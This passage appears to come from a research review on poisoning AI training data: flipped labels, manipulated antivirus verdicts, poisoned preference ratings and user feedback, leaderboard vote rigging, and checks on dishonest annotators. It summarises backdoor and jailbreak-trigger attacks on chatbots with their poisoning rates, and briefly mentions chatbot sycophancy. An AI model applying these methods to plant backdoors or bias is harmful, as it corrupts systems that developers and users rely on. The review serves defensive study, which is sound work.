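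They attacked four pairs of classes with 1,500 flips each, or 3% of the labels. Beforehand, they counted how many pictures an attacker could relabel without the new label differing from those of most of the picture's nearest neighbours.

| Attack | Pictures that could change label unnoticed | Attack success without audit | Attack success after audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck to deer | 0 | 99.7% | 0.2% |
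| Car to truck | 72 | 99.4% | 24.6% |
| Cat to dog | 82 | 94.4% | 24.4% |
| Dog to cat | 265 | 94.7% | 24.3% |

No truck looks much like a deer, so every useful label flip stands out, but some dogs look like cats, and about a quarter of that attack survives. Part of what survives is ordinary confusion, since a model trained on correct labels also mistook 6.1% of the triggered dogs for cats. The count seems a sensible warning sign, but its value as a predictor is uncertain because only one of the four pairs had a count of zero.

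The audit also deleted fewer pictures and took less computing time than SPECTRE, the defence that Jha and colleagues had recommended. For trucks and deer, SPECTRE cut the attack's success rate to 1.0% by deleting 10,000 pictures, a fifth of the dataset. The DINOv2 audit deleted 2,981 and left the model more accurate on ordinary pictures, at 92.2% against 90.9%. Including retraining, the audit took about 8% more computing time than training the model once. SPECTRE took twice as long as training once because it needs a poisoned model to inspect.

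A good detection score did not guarantee a safe model. Confident Learning, a widely used method for finding label errors, scored slightly higher than the audit on the same measure of suspicion for the dog-to-cat attack (95.9% against 95.1%). But when Dey and Islam let each method delete the same number of pictures, the attack worked 67.3% of the time after Confident Learning and 25.7% after the audit. The results differed because the score averages over the whole dataset, while only the most suspicious pictures get deleted.

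An attacker who knew how the audit worked could avoid it. Dey and Islam simulated one who used only flips that the audit would rate as unsuspicious. The audit then found 1.4% of the flips, while the cruder nearest-neighbour check found 58.5%. These restricted attacks were much weaker, even before any deletion. But a real attacker might do better, because the simulated one couldn't redesign the flips from scratch.

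It is also unclear how well the audit would work beyond CIFAR-10. DINOv2 learned from web images and can already classify CIFAR-10's everyday objects with 96.3% accuracy. The audit might be far less useful for medical scans or satellite images, where a developer may have no independent model that works well on such images.

### Labels from antivirus engines

In malware detection, other software does much of the labelling, and an attacker can fool it without joining an annotation workforce. Developers who train models to recognise malicious files often take their labels from VirusTotal, a website that runs uploaded files through more than 70 commercial antivirus engines. They typically treat a file as malicious if enough engines flag it. Ordinary users can upload files, and some of those files later enter training sets.

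*Trust Under Siege* (Lan, Demetrio and colleagues, 2025) describes AndroVenom, an attack on these labels. Many engines search for fragments of known malware, so Lan and colleagues added a small, inactive fragment to harmless Android apps, in a place that common detection models ignore. The engines flagged the apps, but to a detection model they still looked like the harmless originals. A model trained on these labels would therefore learn that apps like these are malicious.

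They uploaded 160 altered apps to VirusTotal, and on average 13 of 62 engines flagged each one. As a control, they repackaged 20,284 apps without the fragment, and no engine flagged any of them. They labelled their uploads as research and had VirusTotal delete the altered apps afterwards.

To avoid polluting real datasets, the researchers simulated the next stage, in which the attacker makes a model flag one chosen app as malware. They generated slightly altered versions of the data that describe TikTok to a detection model, labelled them malicious, and added them to a training set of about 33,000 apps. They tested five combinations of a model and a way of representing apps, each tuned to flag 1% of harmless apps by mistake. Adding five altered versions, or 0.015% of the training data, made four of the five models flag the genuine TikTok app in every run and the fifth flag it in 80% of runs.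 The share of real malware that the models caught changed by less than one percentage point.

Lan and colleagues also mislabelled 328 randomly chosen harmless apps, about 65 times as many, but at the same setting this lowered malware detection by at most two points. The likely reason for the difference is that few other apps closely resemble TikTok, so five near-copies can outnumber the correctly labelled apps around it, as in the small-group problem described earlier.

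The 0.015% figure depends on how many false alarms the developer accepts. When Lan and colleagues tuned the models to flag only 0.1% of harmless apps, one of them never flagged TikTok, even after 1,000 altered versions. Another did not flag TikTok after five versions but flagged it in every run after 500. At this stricter setting, however, the model that never flagged TikTok caught only about 57% of malware, compared with 92% at the looser setting.

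A nearest-neighbour check, which had worked reasonably well on flipped picture labels, failed here. The altered versions of TikTok were one another's nearest neighbours and all had the same wrong label, so each one's label matched its neighbours' labels. With 100 versions in the training set and the models at the looser setting, the attack still worked in at least 90% of runs after the check.

AndroVenom works only if the detection model does not use the part of the app that contains the fragment, and it can only make harmless software look malicious. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Weaponizing Ground Truth*, removed both restrictions in an attack on Windows programs. They identified the few bytes that an antivirus engine's verdict depended on. Changing those bytes in malware could make the engine label it harmless, and adding similar bytes to a harmless program could make the engine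 label it malicious. Both changes were so small that most detection models would represent the file almost as before.

Yang and colleagues labelled the files with 13 real engines, and counted a file as harmless only if all 13 labelled it harmless. They chose 60 targets, half of them malware, and added up to 100 poisoned files for each. Eight detection models then misclassified 92.1% of the original targets on average, or 56.3% with only five poisoned files per target. The reported poisoning rate of 0.06% is for each target, and the files for all 60 together made up 3.7% of the training set. Overall performance on a clean test set still barely changed. The best of six defences reduced the attack's success rate only to 82.1%.

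The attack succeeded 97.9% of the time when the labels came from Microsoft Defender alone, and adding twelve more engines lowered that rate by only about six percentage points. An attacker can put the changes that fool each engine into a single file, and the engines' agreement then makes the wrong label look more trustworthy.

In tests on VirusTotal itself, Yang and colleagues submitted 30 altered harmless programs, and the average number of engines that flagged each one rose from zero to 25.9, well above the threshold of around ten that many dataset builders use. For 30 altered malware files, the average fell from 52.4 to 29.4, so they would still count as malicious. Attackers can probably use VirusTotal to get harmless programs labelled as malware, but it is less clear that they can get malware labelled as harmless. Both teams also assumed that the poisoned files would reach a developer's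 training set, and neither showed this happening to a commercial product.

Yang and colleagues recommend limiting how many near-identical files enter the training set, or giving them less weight. This seems the most direct remedy, because both attacks rely on many close copies of one target. An attacker could vary the copies more, but they would then resemble the target less and probably affect it less. Yang and colleagues also advise developers to record where each file came from, and to run or manually inspect files when the engines disagree or a label suddenly changes. These checks would take a lot of work for every file, but developers could reserve them for public uploads.

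## Poisoned preference ratings and user feedback

Flipping a comparison in preference data affects a chatbot less directly than flipping a picture label affects an image classifier, because the developer usually trains a second model on the comparisons and uses that model to grade the chatbot. Poison can corrupt this second model without changing the chatbot much, as happened in some early experiments.

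### From comparisons to a trained chatbot

The grader is called a reward model. It takes a prompt and an answer and produces a number r, the reward. The raters never supply these numbers. Instead, the developer assumes that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

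This is the Bradley–Terry formula, published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, and a large gap gives a probability near 0% or 100%. Training adjusts the rewards until these probabilities match the recorded choices as closely as possible. The reward gap then equals the log-odds of the recorded preference.

Suppose honest raters prefer A to B 80% of the time on some topic. The odds are 4 to 1, so the log-odds gap is ln 4, or about 1.39. If an attacker flips a randomly chosen fraction f of the comparisons, the expected share favoring A becomes 0.8(1 − f) + 0.2f.

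| Share of comparisons flipped | Recorded preference for A | Reward gap, r(A) − r(B) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 1.39 |
| 20% | 68% | 0.75 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 44% | −0.24 |

The preference reverses once the attacker flips more than half of the topic's comparisons. If 1% of all comparisons are about the topic, the attacker can flip 60% of those by changing only 0.6% of the dataset.

An attacker who works as a rater needs to corrupt even fewer comparisons, because they can choose B every time instead of reversing other people's choices at random. If they rate a share q of the topic's comparisons, the recorded preference for A is 0.8(1 − q), which drops below 50% when q exceeds 37.5%. That is 0.375% of the dataset, although the attacker still has to be assigned that many comparisons on the topic. The example treats every comparison as a choice between the same two answers, but in practice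 the reward model has to generalise from many different pairs, so the reversal would be less clear-cut.

The developer then uses the reward model to train the chatbot by reinforcement learning. The chatbot writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A common algorithm, PPO, subtracts a penalty of strength β from the score when the chatbot moves too far from its starting point. In a simpler method, Best-of-N, the chatbot writes several answers to each prompt and trains on the one with the highest score. A third method, DPO, uses the same formula to train the chatbot directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

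Reinforcement learning can exaggerate a small lean in the ratings. Suppose raters prefer answer B to answer A by 56 to 44, which makes A's reward 0.24 lower than B's. In theory, the best trade-off between reward and the penalty for departing from the original chatbot multiplies the odds of writing A rather than B by e^(gap/β), where the gap is A's reward minus B's and β is the weight of the penalty. If β is 0.1 and the chatbot was equally likely to write either answer before training, it becomes about 11 times as likely to write B as A, and so gives B more than 90% of the time. Real training may stop well before this limit.

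### Corrupting the reward model and changing the chatbot

Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, tested a backdoor planted by a dishonest annotator. The annotator writes harmful requests, adds a secret word to each, and marks the more harmful of two answers as the better one. They simulated this by altering Anthropic's public set of harmlessness ratings and using it to train Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

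The reward model was easy to corrupt. After 212 conversations, or 0.5% of the data, were poisoned, the smaller reward model's accuracy at scoring the safer answer higher fell from 73% to 43% when the secret word was present. Its accuracy on ordinary prompts stayed at about 74%, so a standard test would not have revealed the problem.

The chatbot was much harder to change. The backdoor appeared only when the poisoning rate reached 5%, or about 2,100 conversations, at both model sizes. However, 3% was enough if reinforcement learning went through the data twice, or if all the poisoned conversations concerned one harmful topic. The single-topic backdoor worked poorly on other topics.

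Rando and Tramèr suggest that the process tolerates some poison because honest raters often disagree. The attacker also loses control during reinforcement learning, when the chatbot writes the answers and the reward model scores them. The chatbot has to produce a harmful answer before it can be rewarded for one, and only the poisoned prompts contain the secret word. Even the 5% figure assumes, in the attacker's favor, that nobody checks the ratings and that the developer reuses the annotators' prompts for reinforcement learning.

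In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) poisoned preference datasets by adding comparisons in which the preferred answer mentioned a company or group, such as Coca-Cola or refugees, favourably or unfavourably. The additions made up 1% of one dataset and 4.6% of another. They then trained the chatbot with three rounds of Best-of-N, a form of reinforcement learning, generating 32 answers to each prompt. In most cases, the planted mentions became more common with each round.

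An attack counted as successful if the mentions kept increasing and reached at least 10% of answers, and 18 of 24 attacks met this standard. In 10 of the 12 attempts to plant favourable mentions, the chatbot ended up including them in at least 95% of its answers. Unfavourable mentions were harder to plant.

The two results probably differ partly because *Best-of-Venom* used no trigger. A reward model that always favours Coca-Cola pushes the chatbot the same way on every prompt, while Rando and Tramèr's reward model was corrupted only where the secret word appeared. But a chatbot that praises a soft drink in nearly every answer would be unlikely to pass routine testing, so a real attacker would need a subtler effect.

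Baumgärtner and colleagues also tested the attack with a reward model that had not been poisoned. When this model chose among the poisoned chatbot's answers, it rarely picked one with the planted mention unless most of the answers contained it. They therefore recommend collecting comparisons and fine-tuning examples from different sources, so that one attacker is less likely to poison both.

An attacker can avoid detection by changing something that safety tests don't measure. In *RLHFPoison*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) tried to make a chatbot's answers longer, which costs users more when a provider charges by length. They selected comparisons in which the rejected answer was longer and excluded those where reversing the preference would strongly contradict the original safety judgement. They then reversed the preference in the remaining pairs with the greatest difference in length, up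 to 5% of the dataset.

Poisoning lengthened the average answer from 63 tokens to 86, and 73% of answers were longer than the unpoisoned chatbot's. When Wang and colleagues instead flipped random pairs in which the rejected answer was longer, only 57% of answers were longer. The random flips also raised the share of harmful answers from 7.4% to 13.7%, while the carefully selected flips raised it to 9.9%. Careful selection made the attack stronger and harder to notice, as it did with the picture labels in FLIP.

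Models also differ greatly in how easily they pick up poison. In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) used DPO to run the same attacks on 22 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. In one test they poisoned 3% of the comparisons so that a trigger phrase would make the model mention a particular name. The trigger raised the frequency of mentions, averaged over four names, by less than one percentage point in one model and by 82 points in another. Larger models were not reliably safer. In the Qwen-2.5 family, the increase was 16 points at 3 billion parameters, 78 at 14 billion and 54 at 32 billion.

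Fu and colleagues also found that the logarithm of the frequency rises roughly linearly with the poisoning rate. They conclude that even a minimal amount of poison can change a model substantially, but their fitted lines don't clearly support this. For Llama-3-8B and the name Tesla, each extra percentage point of poison multiplies the frequency by about 4.2. On the same line, a poisoning rate of 0.1% increases the frequency by only about 15%, from roughly one answer in 1,700.

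More recent attacks suggest that 5% is not a general minimum for backdoors. In *GREAT*, Dutta, Xu and colleagues (2025) poisoned 1% of the same Anthropic ratings and trained Llama-3.1-8B with DPO. Their trigger was an angry tone combined with a violent request, so a filter had no odd word to find, and an ordinary user could activate the backdoor by accident. The model gave harmful answers to 72% of such requests, even when the angry wording had not appeared in training, and to 24% of normal inputs. The two studies measured harm differently, so their thresholds are not directly comparable.

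In Dutta and colleagues' experiments, PPO offered only slightly more protection than DPO. With a smaller model and 1% of the data poisoned, the attack succeeded 57% of the time under PPO and 62% under DPO. They also tested six existing defences on another small model with 10% of the data poisoned. The best defence reduced the attack's success rate from 76% to 53%, and the other five left it above 70%.

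### How many flips an attack needs

The thresholds above come from trial and error. In *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) derive limits mathematically for DPO on a simplified model that represents each answer by a fixed list of numbers, called features, and learns only how much weight to give each one.

During training, each comparison pushes the weights towards the features of the preferred answer. If the model gives the recorded choice probability p, the push is proportional to β(1 − p), so it is weaker for choices the model already predicts. Flipping the label produces a push of βp in the opposite direction, a total change of β(1 − p) + βp = β, whatever the value of p. A flip therefore has the same effect at every stage of training, and an attacker who has the whole dataset can calculate in advance which flips will add up to the desired change.

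This also gives a minimum number of flips. Let G be how strongly the original training objective pushes the model away from the attacker's target. Each flip can counter at most 2β of this push, so reaching the target exactly takes at least G/(2β) flips. If β is 0.1 and G is 20, the attacker needs at least 100 flips.

G adds up the pushes from all the comparisons, so it tends to grow as more honest raters contradict the target. An attacker therefore probably needs to poison a proportion of the relevant comparisons, rather than a fixed number, to reverse a preference that honest raters express. The pretraining backdoors described earlier, by contrast, took about 250 documents regardless of the model's size. A rare trigger may avoid the need for a proportional share because few or no honest comparisons contain it.

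Yang, Xu and Lai also prove conditions under which no attack with a given number of flips can reach its target. These conditions are easier to meet when the comparisons are varied, because the effects of different flips are then less likely to add up in one direction. A developer could in principle use these conditions as a guarantee, but they apply exactly only to the simplified model, because the effect of a flip can change during training in a full neural network. The experiments were tiny, with 7 flips among 50 comparisons and 10 among 401, and the researchers built each one so that a successful attack was known to exist.

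### Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings

If a provider trains on its users' ratings, an attacker may need only an account. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who can write prompts and rate answers but can't write the answers. To get a false statement into the training data, this attacker first has to make the chatbot produce it.

The researchers used prompts that made the chatbot choose at random between a true statement and a false one, then gave a thumbs-up to the false one. An even chance works best for the attacker because a user can't reward an answer that never appears, and rewarding one that always appears has little effect.

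Hillel and colleagues first tested how much this kind of training could change a model by putting poisoned examples directly into the training data, which an ordinary user can't do. With 200 poisoned examples among 2,000, a 7-billion-parameter model chose the planted falsehood in 97% of multiple-choice questions and gave it in 93% of open-ended ones. Its score on a general knowledge test fell only from 63.2% to 62.9%. They report that the attack also worked with only a user's access, and that a few hundred interactions could plant invented facts, fake financial news and insecure coding habits.

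These results do not show that a few hundred ratings would change a major commercial chatbot. The poisoning rate in the first test was 10%, whereas 200 ratings among a million would be 0.02%. The invented facts included descriptions of an animal that doesn't exist, so no honest user would be rating answers about it. An attacker promoting a false claim about a well-known company would probably have to outweigh many honest ratings. Obscure subjects and breaking news seem more exposed, because an attacker could supply most of the feedback on them.

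The method also leaves evidence in the attacker's prompt, which has to supply the false statement. A developer could therefore discard ratings of answers that mostly repeat text from the prompt. Limiting how many ratings from one account enter the training set would also help, unless the attacker had many accounts.

User feedback can cause problems even when it is sincere. Hillel and colleagues cite a 2025 OpenAI disclosure about sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter and agree with users, to illustrate a risk of learning from user feedback.

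### Votes on public leaderboards

Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better one. It uses the Bradley–Terry model to turn the votes into a ranking. Rigged votes distort the ranking, but they affect a chatbot's training only if a developer trains on the votes or uses the ranking to decide what to change.

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) shows that hiding models' names does little to stop people from voting for a favourite. The researchers collected many answers to the same prompts from 22 models and trained a simple classifier on the words each model used. With well-chosen prompts, the classifier could tell whether an answer came from a given model more than 95% of the time. An attacker could use such a classifier to recognise the favourite and vote for it whenever it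 appeared.

In simulations based on past votes, moving a model from second place to first took 696 rigged votes, and moving one from fifth to first took 3,127. But the model being promoted rarely appeared, so the attacker needed about 65 conversations for every vote cast, and the move from fifth place took 206,000 conversations. Limiting how many conversations a visitor can start may therefore be more useful than limiting votes.

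An attacker who wants to raise one model's rank can also vote in comparisons that don't include it, because a vote against a close rival can improve that model's position. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) tested such strategies using about 1.7 million past votes on 129 models. Hundreds of new votes were enough to raise a model's rank, and these strategies were far more efficient than voting only when the favoured model appeared.

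Both studies used simulations and did not alter the real ranking. Chatbot Arena said in January 2025 that it knew of no attempts to manipulate the ranking. It already had bot protection, rate limits and a system for detecting malicious users, and it discarded votes on conversations in which a model's name appeared. After the researchers reported the weakness in August 2024, Chatbot Arena worked with them on further defences and began adding reCAPTCHA tests and user logins. These measures make rigging more expensive, but a company with a commercial interest in its rank might still be able to afford it.

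### Automatic checks, AI graders and written criteria

Most of these experiments poisoned human comparisons, but much of the training reward in 2026 comes from other sources. For mathematics and programming, a program can compare the chatbot's answer with a known solution or run the chatbot's code against tests. An attacker then has no rater to corrupt but can still poison the problems.

*Backdoors in RLVR* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that leaves the checking program unchanged. Its prompts combine ordinary problems with harmful requests, worded so that a model that refuses the request also leaves the problem unsolved. Because the program checks only the solution, a harmful answer can earn the reward but a refusal cannot.

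The researchers added 200 such prompts to training sets of 8,000 to 13,000 problems. After training on the poisoned mathematics set, five models with between 3 and 14 billion parameters gave harmful answers to 64–76% of harmful requests containing the trigger, compared with 11–26% after clean training. The attack worked about equally well when they changed the amount of clean data but kept the number of poisoned prompts fixed.

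Guo and colleagues also compared this attack with poisoning at other stages. About 50 poisoned example answers in ordinary fine-tuning had roughly the same effect as 200 poisoned prompts in training with automatic checks. Training with a reward model was the hardest to backdoor, which fits Rando and Tramèr's finding. So replacing raters with automatic checks removes one opportunity for attack but may make backdoors easier to plant. However, the trigger in this attack is a long set of instructions, which a developer who read the training problems would have a good chance of spotting.

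Little evidence seems to have been published on poisoning through AI graders or expert-written criteria, so any assessment has to rely mostly on reasoning. An AI grader trained on poisoned comparisons could pick up the same bias as a poisoned reward model, and might apply it to millions of answers. A biased criterion would affect every answer graded against it, so its author could have far more influence than a single rater. However, reviewers can read a criterion and object to it, which is harder to do with a flipped comparison because it comes with no explanation.

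People still write problems and reference solutions for these systems, set the criteria, and judge qualities such as tone that a program can't easily check. The Mercor and Project Lily contractors described earlier did this kind of work. Automatic checks can replace human judgement where an answer is demonstrably right or wrong, but they don't help much in deciding which of two products a chatbot should recommend or how it should describe a politician. An attacker who wants to sway opinion would be most interested in questions like these.

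## Detecting dishonest annotators

Most checks on annotators are good at finding people who do bad work. They are much less useful against someone who does good work on nearly every item but lies about one subject, and some checks can give that person extra influence.

### Identity verification

Platforms check identities to confirm that each account belongs to one real person and that this person does the work. EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026) reports that Scale's privacy policy allows the company and suppliers such as Persona, a verification firm, to collect selfies, images of identity documents and recordings from Outlier workers at sign-up and periodically afterwards.

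No identity check reveals an annotator's hidden purpose, but a check at sign-up can stop one person from opening many accounts under invented names, and it makes it harder for a banned spammer to return. A selfie requested mid-job works better against rented accounts, unless the account's owner is there to take it. Checking location alone is weak. The Kenyan workers who spoke to AlgorithmWatch's reporters said they could get around it by routing their traffic through a home internet connection elsewhere.

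These checks also burden honest workers. On 27 October 2026 the Vienna privacy group noyb filed five complaints against Scale AI in France, Italy, the Netherlands and Austria. noyb's *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* accuses the company of forcing people through "an invasive biometric verification" to earn money, and of violating their right to data protection. Each complaint concerns an individual worker and covers the biometric checks, trackers on workers' devices, and requests for personal data that Scale allegedly never answered (Rijo, *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers*, 2026). Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI Over Alleged Surveillance* (2026), a summary of Reuters' reporting, says that workers have to send identity documents and a video of their face to Persona, and that the complaints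 object to Scale repeating these checks without explanation.

Scale replied the next day. According to EconoTimes, it called the allegations "unfounded and inaccurate" and said it discloses its practices and obtains contributors' consent. The company said it uses these tools to verify identity, prevent fraud, protect clients' confidential projects and pay people accurately. No regulator had ruled when Rijo's article appeared.

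How freely workers give that consent is debatable when refusing can mean losing paid work. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) raises this question in its review of Outlier's published policies. The platform may keep verification data for up to two years after a worker's last contact. On some projects it also captures the worker's screen about once a minute, and an automated alert can lead to a suspended account or withheld pay, in severe cases after a single image. Scale's legal basis for this screen monitoring is a claim of legitimate interest rather than consent, and EU law requires it to weigh that interest against the workers' rights.

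Workers' complaint is about repeated checks, but these are the checks most likely to catch account rental. Scale seems to have a reasonable security case for some repetition, though it could explain the checks better and perhaps keep the images for less time. The case for the trackers is much weaker, because sending workers' data to advertising networks has no obvious use in catching fraud. A platform could stop doing it without losing any protection.

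Identity checks also support every method that counts votes, because one person or group can control many accounts and present them as independent people. Security researchers call these Sybil accounts. Five matching answers that would be strong evidence from five people are almost no evidence if one person submitted them all.

### Gold questions

A gold question is a task with a known answer, mixed in with ordinary tasks to test the annotator. Suppose a platform gives each annotator 50 gold questions, each with two possible answers, and requires 40 correct. Someone who is right 90% of the time will pass 99 times out of 100, while someone who guesses will pass about once in 84,000 attempts. Gold questions are therefore an inexpensive way to catch random clicking, though they also catch honest people who have misunderstood the instructions.

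A saboteur might be right on 90% of ordinary items but always wrong on targeted ones, which make up 1% of the work. If the gold questions are a random sample of the work, the chance that none of the 50 is a targeted item is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%. Even when a targeted item appears, one wrong answer looks like an ordinary mistake. This saboteur passes the test about 98% of the time, almost as often as the honest annotator.

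A platform would need to ask each annotator 299 random gold questions for a 95% chance of including even one targeted item. It would do better to write gold questions about subjects an attacker is likely to choose, such as companies, politicians or medicines, and to score each subject separately. But the platform would have to guess the subject in advance.

Gold questions require a right answer. In preference data, a platform can test raters with pairs in which one answer is plainly false. A careful saboteur will rate those pairs honestly and can save the dishonest ratings for pairs that can't be used as gold questions because both answers are acceptable.

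Gold questions don't catch workers who use AI chatbots unless the chatbot does badly on the task. A worker who pastes in a capable chatbot's output may well score higher than one who works unaided. Workers can also learn to recognise gold questions by comparing the items they receive, because each gold question goes to far more annotators than an ordinary item does. Platforms can make this harder by using a large pool of gold questions and replacing them often.

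### Majority voting

Repeated labelling means giving the same item to several annotators. Aggregation means combining their answers into one label, most simply by majority vote. Liao, Klugmann and colleagues (2025), in *Minority Reports*, set out the standard calculation for a question with two possible answers. If each of n annotators is wrong with probability φ, independently of the others, then for an odd n:

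P(wrong label) = the sum of C(n, k) φᵏ (1 − φ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ over every k greater than n/2

Here k is the number of annotators who are wrong, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from n.

If five annotators are each wrong 10% of the time (φ = 0.1), the chance that exactly three are wrong is 0.81%, and the chance that four or five are wrong is about 0.05%. Voting therefore cuts the share of wrong labels from 10% to about 0.9%. It works well against carelessness, and against spammers who answer at random as long as they are a small part of the pool.

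Suppose instead that 20% of the pool colludes. The colluders answer ordinary items as honest annotators would, but they all give the same wrong answer on targeted items. A randomly chosen annotator is then wrong about a targeted item with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28. The formula gives an error rate of 13.8% for the labels on targeted items, about 16 times the normal rate, while the rate on all other items stays at 0.9%.

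| Colluders among the five annotators | How often this happens | Chance of a wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.8% | 0.9% |
| One | 41.0% | 5.2% |
| Two | 20.5% | 27.1% |
| Three or more | 5.8% | 100% |

Adding annotators could bring the error on targeted items back below 1%, but the platform would need 25 per item. Liao and colleagues prove that adding annotators to an odd-sized panel helps only if φ is at most one half. In this example, φ exceeds one half once colluders make up more than about 44% of the pool, and each extra pair of votes then makes a wrong label more likely.

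The formula assumes that honest annotators make mistakes independently of one another, and that the platform picks annotators at random, so that one colluder on an item does not make a second more likely. The first assumption is only roughly true. Liao and colleagues analysed more than 212,000 picture-labelling tasks and found that the main reasons workers disagreed with the majority were ambiguous images, differences between workers and fatigue during a shift. An image that confuses one annotator will tend to confuse others too.

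If workers can choose their own tasks, the second condition fails. Three colluders who all pick the same item control its label. In a pool of 1,000 annotators, they are only 0.3% of the workforce, but they can do more damage to the items they choose than 200 colluders could under random assignment. Random assignment is probably the most useful protection a developer can add to majority voting, along with a limit on how many items about one subject an account may label.

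Platforms have an incentive to collect fewer votes per item to save money. Liao and colleagues built a system that predicts which annotators will disagree with the eventual majority and cancels their assignments in advance. In simulations, it removed 35% of the repeated work while preserving more than 99.9% of the labels that the full vote had produced. This tradeoff seems good for ordinary errors, but the simulations treated the full vote as correct, so if colluders had won the vote on an item, their label would have counted as right.

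### Removing annotators who disagree

Annotators' votes also provide evidence about the annotators. In *Brexit Means Brexit*, Rizoiu, Khuu and colleagues (2026) used this evidence to clean up a dataset of Reddit posts and comments. For each post or comment, they paid eight Amazon Mechanical Turk workers to mark it as for Brexit, against it or neither.

The researchers first tested entry requirements on small batches. Restricting the task to English-speaking countries improved agreement, and so did requiring an approval rate of at least 98% and at least 1,000 completed tasks. With the best settings, 79.8% of individual answers matched the majority. When the main annotation work started, agreement fell to 74.6% in the first batch and 71.0% in the second. A few workers who completed many tasks were labelling the texts without reading them, at random or by a fixed rule.

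All of these workers had met the 98% requirement. Rizoiu and colleagues explain that people who post tasks are often reluctant to reject work, so bad workers keep good ratings. The researchers call these workers malicious, but the behaviour they describe is an attempt to save effort.

They then calculated how often each worker's answers matched the majority answer among the other people who had labelled the same items. They flagged anyone below 0.25 and had other workers redo the flagged items, which raised agreement in the two batches to 87% and 91%. For later batches they used an allowlist of workers who had labelled at least 20 items and scored 0.5 or more.

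These thresholds catch some kinds of bad work better than others. With three possible labels, a worker who picks each equally often should match the majority about a third of the time, which is above the 0.25 threshold. The allowlist would exclude that worker but would probably admit one who always answered "neither", because 77.9% of the final dataset had that label. A worker who always chose the rarest label would score about 0.05, well below either threshold.

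A saboteur could easily stay on the allowlist by labelling everything honestly except pro-Brexit texts and marking all of those as "neither". Only about one answer in 22 would be false, which would barely affect the saboteur's score.

### Estimating how reliable each annotator is

Removing the worst annotators still leaves everyone else with an equal vote. A method that the statisticians A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published in 1979 gives more weight to people who seem more accurate, without needing any gold questions. It has to estimate the true labels and the annotators' reliability together, because each depends on the other:

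1. Start with a provisional probability for each item's true label, such as the share of annotators who chose it.
2. Treat those probabilities as correct and estimate an error table for each annotator. For product reviews, the table gives the share of truly positive reviews that the annotator marked positive or negative, and the same for truly negative reviews.
3. Use the error tables to calculate new probabilities for the labels. The probability of a label is proportional to how common it is overall, multiplied by the chance that each annotator would have given their actual answer if that label were true.
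4. Repeat the second and third steps until the numbers settle.

For example, suppose that Ann is 95% accurate and Ben and Cal are each 60% accurate, according to the estimated tables, and that the two labels are equally common. Ann marks a review as positive, and Ben and Cal mark it as negative. The odds that it is positive are (0.95/0.05) × (0.4/0.6)², or about 8.4 to 1. The method therefore overrules the majority and chooses "positive" with 89% confidence.

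The error table is also more informative than a single accuracy score. An annotator who marks every review positive has identical answers in both rows, so the method ignores their votes. An annotator who is reliably wrong is still useful, because the method can reverse their answers. This removes the influence of spammers and crude saboteurs, provided that most of the other votes are good enough to make the first estimate roughly right.

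David Karger, Sewoong Oh and Devavrat Shah later developed a method with stronger mathematical guarantees for a simpler case, in which each annotator has a fixed probability of being right, whatever the item. The platform assigns items at random. The algorithm then alternates between scoring each annotator by how well their answers match the current estimates and updating each item's estimate by adding up the answers, weighted by those scores. It calculates an annotator's weight for an item using only their answers on other items, so that an answer can't increase its own weight.

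Karger, Oh and Shah showed that with their method, the number of votes needed per item grows in proportion to 1/q, where q is the average of (2p − 1)² across the pool and p is an annotator's probability of answering correctly. A perfect annotator contributes 1 to this average and a guesser contributes 0. If one annotator in ten is perfect and the rest guess, q is 0.1 and 1/q is 10. Under simple majority voting, the number grows in proportion to 1/q², which is 100 in the same pool. The method can therefore save a lot of money when many annotators are spammers.

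Neither method protects against colluders who are honest on most items, because both assume that an annotator who is reliable in general is reliable on the item in question. The colluders described earlier are 90% accurate on ordinary items and lie on the 1% they target, so their overall accuracy is 89.1%, against 90% for honest annotators. If three colluders and two honest annotators label a targeted item, the Dawid–Skene calculation gives the false label a probability of about 87% and counts the item against the honest pair.

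Weighting can even help saboteurs who label ordinary items carefully. Suppose the colluders are 98% accurate on ordinary items, which makes them 97% accurate overall. Two of them would lose a simple majority vote against three honest annotators who agree with one another, but with weighting they win, and the false label gets a probability of about 59%. In the method of Karger, Oh and Shah, a false label doesn't affect the annotator's weight on that item, because the algorithm leaves that label out when it calculates the weight.

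Scoring annotators separately by subject is more promising. In the example with 20% colluders and random assignment, most targeted items still get the right label. A colluder would therefore agree with the final label on only 31% of targeted items, compared with 87% for an honest annotator. Over 20 such items, that is about 6 agreements against 17, a large enough gap to notice. But the developer has to look at the right subject, and searching thousands of subjects will produce some gaps by chance. If the colluders control most of the votes on the subject, the scores reverse and honest annotators appear dishonest.

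### Expert review

An expert can check whether a label is correct, not just whether other annotators agree with it. This catches mistakes that a whole group of ordinary workers shares, including those they copied from the same chatbot. But expert review costs much more per item, so developers can usually review only a small part of the data.

Reviewing a random sample is a poor way to find a targeted attack. If 1% of items are targeted and 13.8% of those get a wrong label, the attack has corrupted about 0.14% of all items. An expert who checks 500 random items has about a 50% chance of seeing none of the corrupted ones. The sample will also contain about four ordinary errors, so an expert who does see a corrupted label has little reason to suspect an attack.

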